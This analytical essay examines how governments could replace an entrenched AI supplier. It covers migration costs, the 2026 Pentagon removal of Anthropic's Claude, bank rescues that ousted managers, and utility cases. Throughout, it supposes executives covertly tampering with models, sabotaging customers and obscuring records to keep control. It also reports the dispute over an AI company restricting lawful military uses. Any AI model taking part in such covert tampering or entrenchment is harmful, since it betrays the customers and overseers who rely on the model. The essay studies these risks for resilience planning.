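### What slows a switch in practice

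A developer who reaches models through a gateway can sometimes change supplier by editing one line of code. This is why traffic on OpenRouter moved within two days. The benefits agency would have to do much more to switch.

After rewriting its prompts, the agency would have to test the new model by rerunning old claims, comparing the decisions and finding out why some had changed. Results can vary a lot between users. With GLM-5.2, one developer built two working programs over a weekend for $20, while others complained that its reasoning went in circles and that it invented side tasks. Even Fable 5 needed new tests when it returned, because the new filter sent some requests to a weaker model.

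**Data.** Organisations often use a model to convert each of their documents into a list of numbers that can be searched. Different models produce incompatible numbers, so the agency would have to convert its archive again. If it had paid the old supplier to train a custom version of a closed model, it would normally have to leave that version behind and repeat the training elsewhere. It would need its original records for this, which might be stored on the old supplier's servers.

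**Security approval.** Benefit claims contain private information, and army logistics run on a classified network. Officials would have to examine a new supplier's staff, software and data centres before it handled either. The US military took on a similar task in 2026 when it tried to replace Claude.

One customer can switch suppliers without noticeably affecting others, but thousands switching in the same week would compete for the same spare chips. If a supplier with Menlo's 40% share disappeared, and computing use was proportional to spending, the remaining suppliers would need two-thirds more capacity to serve everyone. They could not build it in time, because the electricity supply and cooling for large data centres can take years to arrange. Building it would also be expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3bn to $5bn.

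However, if a cloud company owned the chips the old supplier used, it could run a rival's model on them. The government could also ration the remaining capacity. Paying benefits and clearing bank transfers probably takes a small part of the computing power that a whole economy uses for AI, so a government that put essential work first might need far less than two-thirds more capacity. But it would have to know in advance which customers did essential work, and the adoption surveys do not record this.

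The slowest of these steps determines how many days replacement takes. An available rival model is little help to an agency if testing it takes three months or if there are no chips to run it on. Organisations can do much of the testing and security approval in advance, but they cannot create national spare computing capacity on their own.

A second supplier may also be less independent than it looks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI during the same summer to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. A customer who had switched from Anthropic to OpenAI to get the newest model would have faced a restriction from the same government. If one company's executives were arrested, the rival would still be a good fallback, because the arrests would not affect its service.

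### Countries that only buy access

Unlike the invented country, most real countries do not have their AI supplier on their own territory. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for advanced AI and produce all 50 of the top-ranked general models. Almost everyone else uses these models over the internet.

Suppose a neighbouring country buys the same models and discovers that the five executives have tampered with its benefit claims too. It can cancel its contracts, but it cannot arrest the executives or put an administrator in charge of their servers. If the host government refuses to act, the neighbour has to either tolerate the tampering or pay the whole replacement cost. If the host does act, the neighbour may lose its service without having any say. High separability would help the neighbour only if the host chose to keep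 foreign customers connected.

At a G7 summit five days after the June order, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called the order "strictly nationalist", pleaded for continued access and promised more money for French AI companies, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls another country's infrastructure can unplug it. Nolan (2026) notes in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that foreign suppliers already provided over four-fifths of the European Union's technology and 70% of the cloud services it used.

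Macron's plea suggests that dependence could also protect a controlling group if allies who fear losing a service press the host government to leave the supplier alone. In June, they asked for access to the models and had no quarrel with Anthropic's managers, so a government can ask for the systems to keep running without asking for the executives to stay.

Most countries cannot build a rival to the leading models. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single large training run to cost more than $1bn by 2027, with the cost rising each year. For sensitive government work, they suggest running open-weight or licensed models on domestically controlled machines, which they estimate would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. These models would not match the strongest ones, but they would keep the most important work going if a foreign supplier disappeared.

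Even this could leave a country exposed. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index in which about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. In July 2026, there were also reports that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to keep their own lawful copies of model weights and the machines to run them, rather than rely on downloading a model during a crisis.

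## What happened when the Pentagon tried to drop Anthropic's models?

In February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models. He gave the Pentagon, which ran them on classified networks, six months to phase them out. This is probably the closest any case has come to testing how hard it is for a state to remove an embedded AI supplier, though nobody had caught Anthropic's executives tampering with anything.

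### How the Pentagon came to rely on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed and mostly undisputed history. In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200m.

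Fortune (2026) reported on 7 March that Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised for classified settings. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, raised this with the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. Michael recalls a "whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders saw that they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". He was defending the decision to drop Anthropic, so he had a reason to stress the danger. Still, few officials have admitted on the record to depending this much on one AI company.

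The details of how the military used Claude are less certain, because many come from anonymous sources. Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors for a report that Air Force Times published in March as *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Two people familiar with the Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting made by the software company Palantir, said it used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Others said staff used Claude to search large datasets and write software.

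Reuters also reported that Claude supported American operations in the conflict with Iran, and its sources said the military was still using it there after the ban. The military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict, with humans making the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

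Anthropic's terms had always prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in a contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on another Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two.

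The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later made the same argument more calmly. According to MeriTalk, he said that the military needs full access to any model it builds into sensitive systems, and that operational control does not belong to a technology company.

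The Pentagon also denied wanting either of the forbidden uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. Its objection, then, was to a company setting the limits at all. As an example, Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception.

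Supporters outside government put more weight on reliability. Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic's case was partly technical. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that a promise to stay within the law was not enough, because AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". The company also said that giving up these limits would contradict its founding purpose.

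Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one. In Anthropic's view, it was declining to provide its product for two purposes, and the Pentagon was free to buy from another company.

How much that freedom matters depends on how hard Anthropic's models are to replace. Anthropic's refusal has little effect if the Pentagon can quickly buy an equally good model elsewhere, but otherwise it works more like a veto, whatever Anthropic intends. Hegseth told the company on 24 February that he had "many other vendors to choose from", which is hard to reconcile with Michael's remark about having no alternative. Perhaps both were partly right, since good rival models existed but had barely been used for classified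 work.

### The order to stop

At the same meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers who might sabotage its systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

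Trump announced the ban in a social media post the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth followed with his own post, which also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. Two days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, a period that ended on 1 September.

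Both men wanted Claude to keep working during the phase-out. Trump warned Anthropic to "be helpful" or face "major civil and criminal consequences", and Hegseth declared that the company would keep providing its services for up to six months. The government was calling Anthropic a threat to national security while ordering it to keep supplying the armed forces. Anthropic's lawyers pointed out this contradiction, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

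If officials really feared sabotage, the six-month delay is strong evidence that the Pentagon depended on Claude, because they accepted that risk rather than stop using it immediately. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the fear was probably a pretext. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." If the court is right, the delay shows that the Pentagon needed time to replace Claude, but not how much risk it would have accepted to get that time.

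Civilian agencies moved much faster. On the day of Trump's post, the General Services Administration suspended Claude on the AI platform it runs for other agencies. The government's personnel office blocked it too. The Treasury had removed Claude from its systems by the end of the following week, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". But on 2 March, after the president had ordered it to stop using Anthropic's models, the health department was still asking employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

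These agencies probably treated Claude as useful but not essential. The government's lawyers later described the cut-offs as "internal IT housekeeping" among "optional AI models", although making the orders sound minor helped their case. Apparently, some offices could remove Claude within days while others needed many months, depending on how much work people had built around it.

### Two laws and two courts

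Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, which the company had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | First designation | Second designation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
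| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early decision | 26 March: the court blocks the designation | 8 April: the court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

The California injunction also blocked Trump's and Hegseth's announcements of 27 February and restored the situation that existed before them. But Judge Rita Lin did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and said it could switch to other suppliers by lawful means.

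In her August judgment, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. Officials had also given the company no chance to respond before punishing it and had skipped steps the law requires. She rejected their central technical claim, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation.

The judges in Washington, by contrast, refused to suspend the second designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during a war. From then on, Anthropic could not take part in Pentagon contracts but could still work with other agencies. Defense contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

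The same court upheld the second designation in September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority read "manipulate" to include training Claude to refuse certain tasks, even without a bad motive. The majority also thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract dispute, not to punish Anthropic's speech. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was about hostile or deceptive conduct and that the majority's reading would catch contractors who enforced lawful restrictions in good faith.

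The majority also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over reviewing Claude's uses system by system, which would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. If a government doesn't know exactly where a model is embedded, checking each use before deciding what to remove may take months.

National Law Review warns that the ruling could let the government exclude almost any online service, because a provider that can cut off a customer for not paying could count as a supply-chain risk. The ruling makes it legally easier for a government worried about a powerful AI supplier to exclude it, but the government still has to find and install a replacement.

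On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed several earlier rulings in favour of the executive. The Pentagon's ban was still in force at that point.

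### What replacing Claude involved

The Pentagon began replacing Anthropic's models within weeks. By 18 March it was starting to use OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud, and senior officials expected the replacement to take more than a month, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*. OpenAI had announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Contractors told Reuters they were also considering models from Google and xAI.

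Tax Heal's *Pentagon Tests OpenAI and Google Models to Replace Anthropic’s Claude* reports that 25 experienced users in five military commands gave identical prompts to OpenAI's and Google's models and compared the answers. Tax Heal is a weak source for military matters, but the test it describes is a sensible way to choose a replacement.

One of Reuters' unnamed sources said Palantir would have to replace Claude in Maven with another model and rebuild parts of its software. Developers had also used Claude to create agents, programs that work through large amounts of data with little supervision, and expected to lose them in the switch.

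Replacement systems also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a new system could take 12 to 18 months, two to three times as long as the Pentagon had allowed. An anonymous contractor said only that recertification could take months. These estimates may not apply to every system, and the Pentagon could speed up its own approvals, but the range shows how uncertain d, the number of days that replacement takes, can be even for the people doing the work.

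Some staff had already stopped using Claude. One official said they were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", and that people now did some of the tasks Claude had done by hand, using tools such as Microsoft Excel. This was slower and, in the official's view, wasteful. But staff could still do these tasks without Claude, so losing it reduced their daily productivity without stopping the work.

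Others resisted. A Pentagon technologist said that some colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting on a settlement before the six months ran out. A contractor called Claude "the best" and complained that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Another senior official accepted that developers were frustrated but said they should not have relied on a single tool.

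A simple cost comparison can miss this resistance. Hegseth could order the removal, but thousands of people had to carry it out, and some of them preferred Claude. Contractors also had to choose between moving fully to a new supplier and keeping their systems ready for Claude's return. Keeping them ready makes sense if a settlement looks likely, but it leaves contractors partly dependent on Claude.

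Trade associations for government contractors described similar trouble in a brief supporting Anthropic. They wrote of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray" and said that members might have to re-engineer products that contained work done with Claude. The associations wanted the ban lifted, so they had reason to emphasise the damage. However, at least one Anthropic partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, completed a switch to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

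It is unclear whether the Pentagon finished the phase-out by 1 September. Contractors were evidently still removing Claude from their work in late September, because National Law Review expected the removal to accelerate after the appeals court's ruling. Contractors were also unsure what the ban covered. For example, a company might not use Claude to build anything for the Pentagon but still have it inside its accounting software.

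It is unclear whether Anthropic lost its contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says that the Pentagon cancelled them after the designation. But the government's lawyers later argued in California that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, and Lin replied that this was because of her injunction.

After Anthropic announced a newer model, Mythos, on 7 April, the National Security Agency and NASA began to deploy it, according to news reports cited in Lin's judgment. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, so one of the Pentagon's own agencies was apparently starting to use Mythos while the Pentagon was trying to remove Anthropic's earlier models.

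### How far the case carries over to an exposed group

The Pentagon's leaders ordered Claude's removal even though they knew they had relied on a single supplier for classified work. They kept to the ban during a war, when losing a useful system might be especially harmful. Officials who feel that a company is challenging their authority may accept great expense and disruption to replace its system, or may not stop to estimate either. The Pentagon's decision is evidence against the idea that embedded suppliers are safe because governments will always put continuity first.

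But removing Anthropic was easier in some ways than removing the five executives would be. The company openly disagreed with the government, made no threat to withdraw Claude or damage anything, and offered to help with the move. The Pentagon could also turn to several rivals with strong models and a commercial interest in taking over the work. If only one company had models good enough for the job, Hegseth's remark about other vendors would have been empty.

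In the earlier formula, officials hesitate to remove the group because doing so might provoke sabotage. Michael and Hegseth used the fear of sabotage to argue for removal, saying the military would be safer without the supplier. Such fear may therefore give officials a reason to start looking for a replacement as well as a reason to delay switching to it.

In other ways, Anthropic's case was harder. Nobody had evidence that its leaders were tampering with Claude or trying to take power. Many users thought the ban was foolish, and some expected it to end in a settlement, so they had little reason to hurry. If an auditor had shown that Amodei was using Claude to sabotage units whose commanders he disliked, those users might have worked much faster to replace Claude. Or they might have argued for keeping the software and removing Amodei.

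The legal obstacles would probably be smaller too. Lin ruled against the government largely because it had punished a company for its opinions, ignored required procedures and could not show any real sign of sabotage. Those reasons might not apply to a guilty group, and proof of deliberate tampering would fit the wording of both laws much better. The courts did slow this removal, but their effect on the military was mostly indirect. Neither court ever required the Pentagon to keep Claude, and the lawsuits mainly kept open the possibility that it would come back.

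The government also never tried to separate Claude from the people who controlled it. Hegseth could either make Anthropic accept his terms or drop its products. Nobody proposed putting new managers in charge of the company so that Maven could keep using the same model. The months of rebuilding and recertification are part of replacing a supplier, and they don't show how hard it would have been to remove Amodei and his colleagues while keeping Claude.

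The Pentagon had also used Claude for only about two years when Trump announced the ban, and some staff could still do Claude's work in Excel. After ten years of using a system, staff would probably have fewer such fallbacks.

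## When banks were too big to fail, did their managers stay?

The Pentagon tried to drop a product and paid little attention to who ran the company behind it. In several financial crises, governments have instead kept institutions running and dismissed their leaders.

### How a bank becomes too big to fail

In May 1984, Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States, lost about 30% of its funding in ten days. According to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*, regulators would not let it close because it provided services to hundreds of smaller banks, at least 180 of which stood to lose substantial sums if it failed. Depositors at those banks might then have withdrawn their money, and regulators feared for at least two other large banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which normally insured deposits only up to $100,000, promised to protect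 all of Continental's creditors.

The danger may have been smaller than regulators feared. Economists who studied other banks' share prices found mixed and generally weak evidence that investors expected the trouble to spread.

Lenders charge a bank less interest when they expect the government to rescue it. Suppose they think a bank has a 2% chance of failing in any year, and they would lose half their money if it did. They need about one percentage point of extra interest to cover the risk. If they expect the government to cover their losses in nine out of ten failures, they need only a tenth of a point, and a bank that borrows $100bn saves $900m a year. The bank also has less reason to be careful, because its owners keep the profits from risky loans while taxpayers may cover the losses. Critics made both complaints after the Continental rescue.

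A government can rescue a bank without keeping its managers. The FDIC's *Continental Illinois and “Too Big to Fail”* calls "too big to liquidate" the more accurate term, because shareholders of large failed banks lost their investments and managers lost their jobs.

### Five institutions that outlived their leaders

In July 1984, the FDIC took over $4.5bn of Continental Illinois's bad loans and agreed to take 80% of the bank's parent company. The rescue plan removed the top managers and the board, and put two outsiders in charge.

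The same board had been much less compliant two years earlier, after Continental lost heavily on loans it had bought from a reckless Oklahoma bank. According to the journalist William Greider, whose account the FDIC cites, the chairman of the Federal Reserve urged the directors to change both the managers and the lending policy, but they refused. The FDIC's chairman recalled their answer as "this will be the end of the bank and you will be to blame". He added that it would take "real gumption" for a regulator to accept that responsibility. The official who supervised national banks gave Congress a different explanation, saying that regulators thought the top managers were capable and had a recovery plan.

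If Greider is right, the directors stayed for two years partly because nobody in government wanted to be blamed for a collapse. By 1984, the bank was collapsing with them in charge and needed public money to survive, so the warning that removing them could cause a collapse no longer protected them.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had $5.4tn of debt and guaranteed mortgage securities outstanding when their regulator, the FHFA, took control on Sunday, 7 September 2008. According to *Statement of FHFA Director James B. Lockhart* (2008), the regulator assumed the powers of both boards and managements, and the businesses would open as normal on Monday. Both chief executives were leaving, but Lockhart asked them to help with the handover. He wanted almost everyone else to stay. He also halted all the companies' lobbying immediately.

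A month later, Lockhart told Congress that the companies' borrowing costs had fallen, according to CU Times' *Fannie Mae Freddie Mac Takeover Yielding Positive Results Says FHFA* (2008). The government's financial backing probably caused most of the fall, but replacing the two chief executives evidently did not drive lenders away.

The US government rescued the insurer AIG with an $85bn loan on 16 September 2008 and removed its chief executive, Robert Willumstad, the next day (Insurance Journal, *Timeline of U.S. Government's Rescue, Sale of AIG*, 2012). Willumstad had joined the company's management only that year. AIG told regulators that it had ended his employment "without cause" (ThinkAdvisor, *AIG Files Executive Change Report*, 2008), so nobody had to prove misconduct to replace him.

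Rick Wagoner had run **General Motors** since 2000. PBS NewsHour (2009) reported that President Barack Obama's car-industry task force forced him out in March 2009, while the company was asking for more public money, and that most of the board would also leave. His successor, Fritz Henderson, had worked there since 1984. He took the company through bankruptcy and resigned that December.

All these leaders had presided over heavy losses, but none was trying to take power or had threatened to damage the business as they left. The government also had leverage over them because their companies could not survive without its money. A profitable AI supplier would not need a rescue, so a government would lack this leverage over the five executives and would have to rely on its legal powers to remove them.

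### The traders AIG wanted to keep

AIG replaced its chief executive in a day, but it was reluctant to lose about 400 people at its financial products unit. The unit had sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a bond or loan goes bad, and its losses were the main reason AIG needed rescuing. *Extent of Federal Agencies’ Oversight of AIG Compensation Varied* (SIGTARP, 2009), an audit by the bailout programme's inspector general, reports that officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York saw the traders' deals as a source of risk but believed AIG needed the same traders to manage and unwind them. In March 2009, AIG paid the unit's staff about $168m in retention awards, which caused a public outcry.

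AIG defended the payments in a document that the blogger jespirals reposted as *The White Paper on AIGFP* (2009). The unit still held about $1.6tn of derivatives, many of them custom-made, and traders had to continuously adjust its protection against market movements. AIG argued that replacing the key people "would not be practical on a large scale".

The document also describes what could happen if the senior managers of AIG's French subsidiary resigned. The French banking regulator could appoint someone to run the subsidiary, but the appointment would count as a default under contracts that included $234bn of credit default swaps. Unwinding the swaps could cost tens of billions of dollars, so an official takeover could have caused the losses it was meant to prevent. An AI supplier could write a similar clause into its licences, so that customers lost the right to use its models as soon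 as an administrator took charge.

AIG had good reason to exaggerate how much it needed the staff of its financial products unit. Its retention awards included $7,700 for a kitchen assistant. Insurance Journal's *AIG Owes $195 Million to Financial Product Unit Employees* (2010) reports that by January 2010, a substantial number of the staff due the next round of payments no longer worked there. AIG was still in business. But the unit had closed more than a quarter of its trades by March 2009, starting with its most complicated positions, so some traders may have been essential in the autumn of 2008 but no longer needed a year later.

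In the invented country, the supplier's engineers are the closest match to these traders. The government could pay the engineers to stay without leaving the five executives in charge of them.

### How often rescued bankers kept their jobs

The famous dismissals were not typical of American banking. ESCP Business School's *Bank risk after bailouts* summarises a study of 453 listed banks, 211 of which took money from the government's Troubled Asset Relief Program. From 2008 to 2010, chief executives of the rescued banks were significantly more likely to keep their jobs than those at other banks. Over the next three years, they were 15% less likely to remain.

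The researchers suggest that boards may not have wanted to change leaders during a crisis, or may have struggled to recruit anyone while pay was capped. They also think political connections mattered. An earlier version of their study, *The Effect of Bank Bailouts on CEO Careers* (Bunkanwanicha, Di Giuli and Salvadè, 2018), found that rescued banks replaced their chief executives mainly after losing allies on the congressional committees that oversaw the aid. A separate study reported by Boston College found higher executive turnover at banks that took the aid than at banks that refused it.

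Dependence on the banks seems to have delayed many of these departures without preventing them. The delay was harmful, because the rescued banks took more risk only where the chief executive stayed. A failing banker who stays two more years may make more bad loans, but executives trying to gain power could use that time to make their removal impossible.

Governments can also discipline managers by threatening to take away some of their control. The Treasury gained the right to appoint up to two directors at a rescued bank that missed six quarterly dividends. *The carrot and the stick*, a study of this rule, found a sharp break at five missed payments, which suggests that banks made an effort to avoid the sixth. Banks where the Treasury appointed directors performed better and paid their chief executives less.

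### Too big to jail

HSBC was solvent when American prosecutors caught it breaking the law, so it resembles the five executives' company more closely than a failing bank does. In December 2012, it admitted that its weak controls had let drug traffickers launder at least $881m, and that it had moved money for customers under American sanctions. It paid about $1.9bn under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges and later drop them if the company keeps its promises. Prosecutors charged no HSBC executives. The bank could have lost its licence to operate in the United States if it had been convicted.

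Three months later, the attorney general, Eric Holder, told a Senate committee that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because a criminal charge might harm the national or even the world economy. In May 2013, he said that people had misunderstood him and that no bank was too big to jail. But in 2016, Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee concluded from internal government documents that Justice Department leaders had overruled prosecutors who wanted to charge HSBC. British officials had also warned Washington about the financial consequences. The staff were Holder's political opponents, but his first statement supports much of their account.

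Fear of economic disruption apparently protected HSBC from a conviction. It is less clear whether that fear protected the bank's leaders, because the chairman and chief executive from the main years of misconduct had left before the settlement. The fear also does not explain why nobody went to prison, because arresting a banker does not cancel the bank's licence. Prosecutors could still have charged individuals if they had the evidence.

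A large bank could be convicted of a crime without having to close. Credit Suisse pleaded guilty in May 2014 to helping Americans evade tax, and American regulators let it keep operating. Its chief executive, Brady Dougan, stayed until the following year.

Boards may wait for an official finding before they act. Casu, Gallo and Kalotychou studied fines that American regulators imposed on listed European banks between 2009 and 2018. They found that banks were more likely to dismiss their chief executives after a fine, but not during the investigation. An AI supplier's board that waited this long would give the five executives time to hide evidence or change the models again.

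### What made replacement possible

Lockhart could take over two boards in a weekend because a new law had widened his authority as regulator. President George W. Bush had signed it less than six weeks earlier, according to NCRC's *Summary of the Current State of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (2008). Legal power is not always enough, however. At Continental in 1982, regulators had some formal powers but were unwilling to use them openly.

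Deposit insurance helps too, because people whose savings are safe have little reason to withdraw them when the managers change. At Continental, insured deposits made up only about 15% of what the bank owed, so the FDIC had to protect its other creditors as well. Money can replace a lost deposit, but the benefits agency would need a working fallback to decide thousands of claims by Friday.

New managers also have to understand what they have taken over. Bankers can usually read another bank's loan files, and the departing chief executives were not the only people with access to their banks' systems. AIG was much harder to understand. A team from the New York Fed was on site within fifteen days of the signing of the loan agreement, but AIG couldn't give a complete account of its own pay. It had about 630 compensation plans and 60 payroll systems, and officials were still trying to make sense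 of them a year later. Five executives who wanted to stay could deliberately leave their company's records similarly disorganized.

### What resolution plans added

After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required large American banks to write resolution plans, often called living wills, which explain how the authorities could wind up a bank without a general panic. A bank has to identify its critical operations and the staff, contracts and computer systems they need. The derivatives contracts of AIG's French subsidiary had allowed trading partners to cancel immediately just because a regulator had stepped in. Regulators later made the largest banks change their own contracts to prevent this.

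Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday, 10 March 2023, about three months after filing its first resolution plan. By Monday, the FDIC had moved the bank's deposits into a temporary bank under a new chief executive, Tim Mayopoulos, and customers could access their money. The managers were replaced quickly, but the government protected large depositors' uninsured money because it feared that making them bear losses would spread the panic.

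A week later, the crisis at Credit Suisse tested a more detailed plan. The Swiss authorities had spent years preparing to restructure the bank in an emergency, but on 19 March they arranged for its rival UBS to buy it. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that using the plan was legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage. The Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, later concluded that the plan could have been carried out. In a crisis, then, officials may reject even a workable plan if they don't trust it. A similar plan for an AI supplier would be more convincing if someone had already rehearsed it.

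### Would a government rescue an AI company?

An AI company is financially important if its bankruptcy would hurt investors, lenders and share prices, and operationally important if other organisations' work stops when its systems stop. Recent arguments about rescuing AI companies are mostly about financial importance.

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested in an interview that the government might provide a "backstop" for the company's finances. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea. Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* quotes Altman as saying, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail". He said that other companies would keep serving customers.

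Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* argues that OpenAI gains more from looking too big to fail than it would from being rescued. The impression makes it politically risky for a government to stop supporting the company, and it reassures investors and the partners building its data centres. This resembles the cheap borrowing that large banks enjoy, except that OpenAI could benefit even if no rescue came.

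The best argument for a rescue is that the damage would spread. Daleep Singh, a former deputy national security adviser, told Axios that if OpenAI stumbled, its rivals would feel less pressure to buy chips. He thought as much as half of the AI investment supporting American economic growth could stop. Chips also serve as collateral for billions of dollars of loans, so falling chip prices would leave lenders with less security. But Singh did not expect the government to step in.

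Leicht also doubts that the government would bail out OpenAI. Governments saved carmakers for their jobs and the aircraft maker Lockheed for its military value, but OpenAI employs comparatively few people, and a crash would make AI look less strategically important. Other companies could take over much of OpenAI's computing power and staff. Because AI is unpopular, a bailout would be too. Leicht still supports government help for the industry as a whole, including help with its financial risks, as long as it doesn't protect one company's competitive position. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a 2026 Open Markets Institute report, Sherer describes the AI boom as increasingly like a speculative bubble and urges policymakers to prepare now to resist bailout demands.

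A company's financial importance does little to protect its executives. Shareholders could lose everything in a bankruptcy while the models kept running, because creditors would want to keep a service that customers were paying for. A government that rescued the company could demand new managers in return, as the US government did at AIG. A small, profitable supplier could also be vital to its customers' operations even if its bankruptcy would barely move the stock market. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in June 2026 for reasons other than the company's finances.

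The two kinds of importance could still reinforce each other. If the five executives' company had borrowed heavily, their arrest might frighten its lenders while the benefits agency was worrying about Friday's payments. The finance minister could calm the lenders with a guarantee, much as the FDIC did at Continental, but she would still need someone who could keep the models running.

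## Have exposed operators of critical services been removed?

A failing bank has to accept new managers if the government demands them in return for a rescue. But companies that run power lines, gas stores, post office computers or rockets are not always short of money, and some rely on foreign factories or on software that few outsiders understand.

Seven cases since 2018 show how governments have dealt with companies that run critical services. The questions for each are what had come to light, who depended on the service, whether the people in charge lost control, and what happened to the service. The cases are well known and not a random sample, and when officials discover wrongdoing but quietly leave everyone in place, there is rarely a case to study. Nobody had exposed wrongdoing at two of the companies, Bulb and SpaceX, and none of the seven was trying to take power.

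### PG&E after the Camp Fire

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies power to about 16 million people in northern and central California. In November 2018, one of its worn-out transmission lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and burned down almost 14,000 homes in the Paradise area. According to KQED's *PG&E Pleads Guilty to Involuntary Manslaughter in Deadly Camp Fire*, the company agreed to plead guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire, and to pay about $4m, including the maximum fine. KQED noted after the June 2020 hearing that prosecutors had charged no executives.

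PG&E was bankrupt when it entered the plea, according to Bloomberg Law's *PG&E Pleads Guilty to Killing 84 People in 2018 Camp Fire* (2020). Its leaders changed several times without interrupting the power supply. Geisha Williams, the chief executive at the time of the fire, left in January 2019, about two weeks before the bankruptcy filing. Her successor, Bill Johnson, was already leaving when he entered the guilty pleas, according to an Associated Press report excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2020). Five people, including two temporary replacements, ran PG&E between the fire and January 2021. Most of the directors also left. PG&E did cut off hundreds of thousands of customers in October 2019, but that was to stop its lines from starting more fires in windy weather.

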